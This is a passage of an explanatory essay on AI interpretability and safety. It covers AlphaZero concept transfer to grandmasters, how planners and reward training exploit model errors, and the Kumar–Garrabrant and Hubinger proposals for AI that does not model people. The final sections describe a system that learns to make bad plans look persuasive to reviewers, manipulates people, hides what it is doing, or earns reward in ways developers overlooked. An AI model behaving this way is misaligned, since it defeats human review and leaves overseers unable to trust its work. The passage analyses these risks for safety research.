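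Other unnamed features come from the model's design. MacMillan and Ouellette found some that followed the grid on which GraphCast does its calculations, often regardless of the weather. The autoencoder can also make features hard to interpret, because the standard type can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, according to *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026).

A feature without a database label may still be comprehensible, because databases are incomplete. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. Human language can therefore describe much of what the model learned from proteins, even where experts had no existing term.

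### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept that a machine found without them. AlphaZero was trained without any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its internal numbers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people did not already have.

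AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared its internal numbers along the line of play it preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse line, $z_t^-$. They then searched for a direction $v$ that separated the two at every step while using as few of the numbers as possible:

$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t$$

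The researchers kept a direction only if examples of it helped another network learn and it contained information missing from human games. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated such concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports their scores and counts an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

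| Grandmaster | Positions per test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but one solved only one more position than before. The second set of positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The players' comments also suggest that they understood the plans, which they called clever and sometimes "not natural". They didn't learn every concept, though. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position about giving up material to gain space, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later position based on the same concept.

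Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters rely on general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero drops them more readily when a position calls for it. If so, people can learn to anticipate some of its moves, but only after studying solutions it has already produced.

### Adding a planner or a reward

Even someone who can't predict any of AlphaZero's moves can predict that it will probably win. All its plans aim at winning, and knowing this helps people predict the result of a game more than any list of AlphaZero's concepts would.

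When a developer adds a planner to a model of physical data, an observer has to know the planner's objective to predict what the system will do. Suppose a model predicts the water level in a river for any setting of a dam's gates. Hydrology is a good guide to the model's forecasts. A planner then uses the model to compare thousands of gate settings and picks the one that scores best. With the same data and river model, the system may empty the reservoir before heavy rain if the objective is to prevent floods downstream, or keep the gates shut if it is to store water for a dry summer.

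Planning also makes the model's errors matter more. Suppose 1,000 gate settings are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner will choose the setting with the largest error in its favour, which on average will score about 3.2 points too high. A model can therefore do well on tests of average accuracy and still produce poor plans.

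Training with a reward has a similar effect. It changes the model so that its outputs score well instead of matching what would happen naturally. To predict the result, an observer has to know exactly what earns the reward, including any way to earn it that the developer overlooked.

Predicting can sometimes involve planning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) points out that a model that can identify the best action for some agent probably has to run a kind of search for it. Predicting air pressure readings doesn't require this, but predicting records of chess games or financial markets might, because the players and traders were planning.

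### The case for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on advanced AI that doesn't model people at all, mainly because people could then trust their own checks more. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and experts review the plan. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good is probably good, but a system that can predict what impresses reviewers may have found a plan that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

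For illustration, suppose that 10% of possible plans are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, half of the approved plans are good. If the system has learned to make bad plans persuasive, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, only one in seven approved plans is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A faulty system with an accurate model of human psychology could more easily manipulate people or hide what it was doing. In the worst case, a mistake as small as a reversed sign could make a system work against human preferences it understood very well. The same mistake in a system that only solved puzzles would probably do less harm.

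Hubinger turned the idea into a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use interpretability tools to check that it processed nothing else. Such a model might help cure diseases and would be less able to deceive people.

Removing human writing from the training data reduces what a system can learn about people but doesn't eliminate it. People choose what to measure, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever created it. A system that learns from people's corrections also learns what they notice and what they miss.

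A system that knows nothing about people may also misunderstand what they want. If it is told to minimise the average journey time, it might run fast trains between busy districts and leave a hospital without a stop. Any resident would know this was unacceptable, but nobody put that in the instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this is a serious problem, because nobody knows how to fully specify complicated tasks without relying on some understanding of people. Reviewers would probably notice the missing hospital stop, but in less familiar fields they might not know what to look for.

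Hubinger also warns that the most capable version of STEM AI might still develop goals that conflict with human interests, or create other models that do consider people. He adds that STEM AI couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans, but its inventions could make those systems easier to build.

Competitiveness is another obstacle. In 2020 Hubinger left open how well a STEM-only system would compete with other kinds of AI. Protein-structure models have since shown how much a specialised system can do, but the models behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026 were first trained on human writing. A developer who did without it would need another way to make a model capable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

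Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that a system should model people very well or not at all, and that developers should decide which early on. Developers who build a robot model from a language model's weights have already ruled out not modeling people at all.
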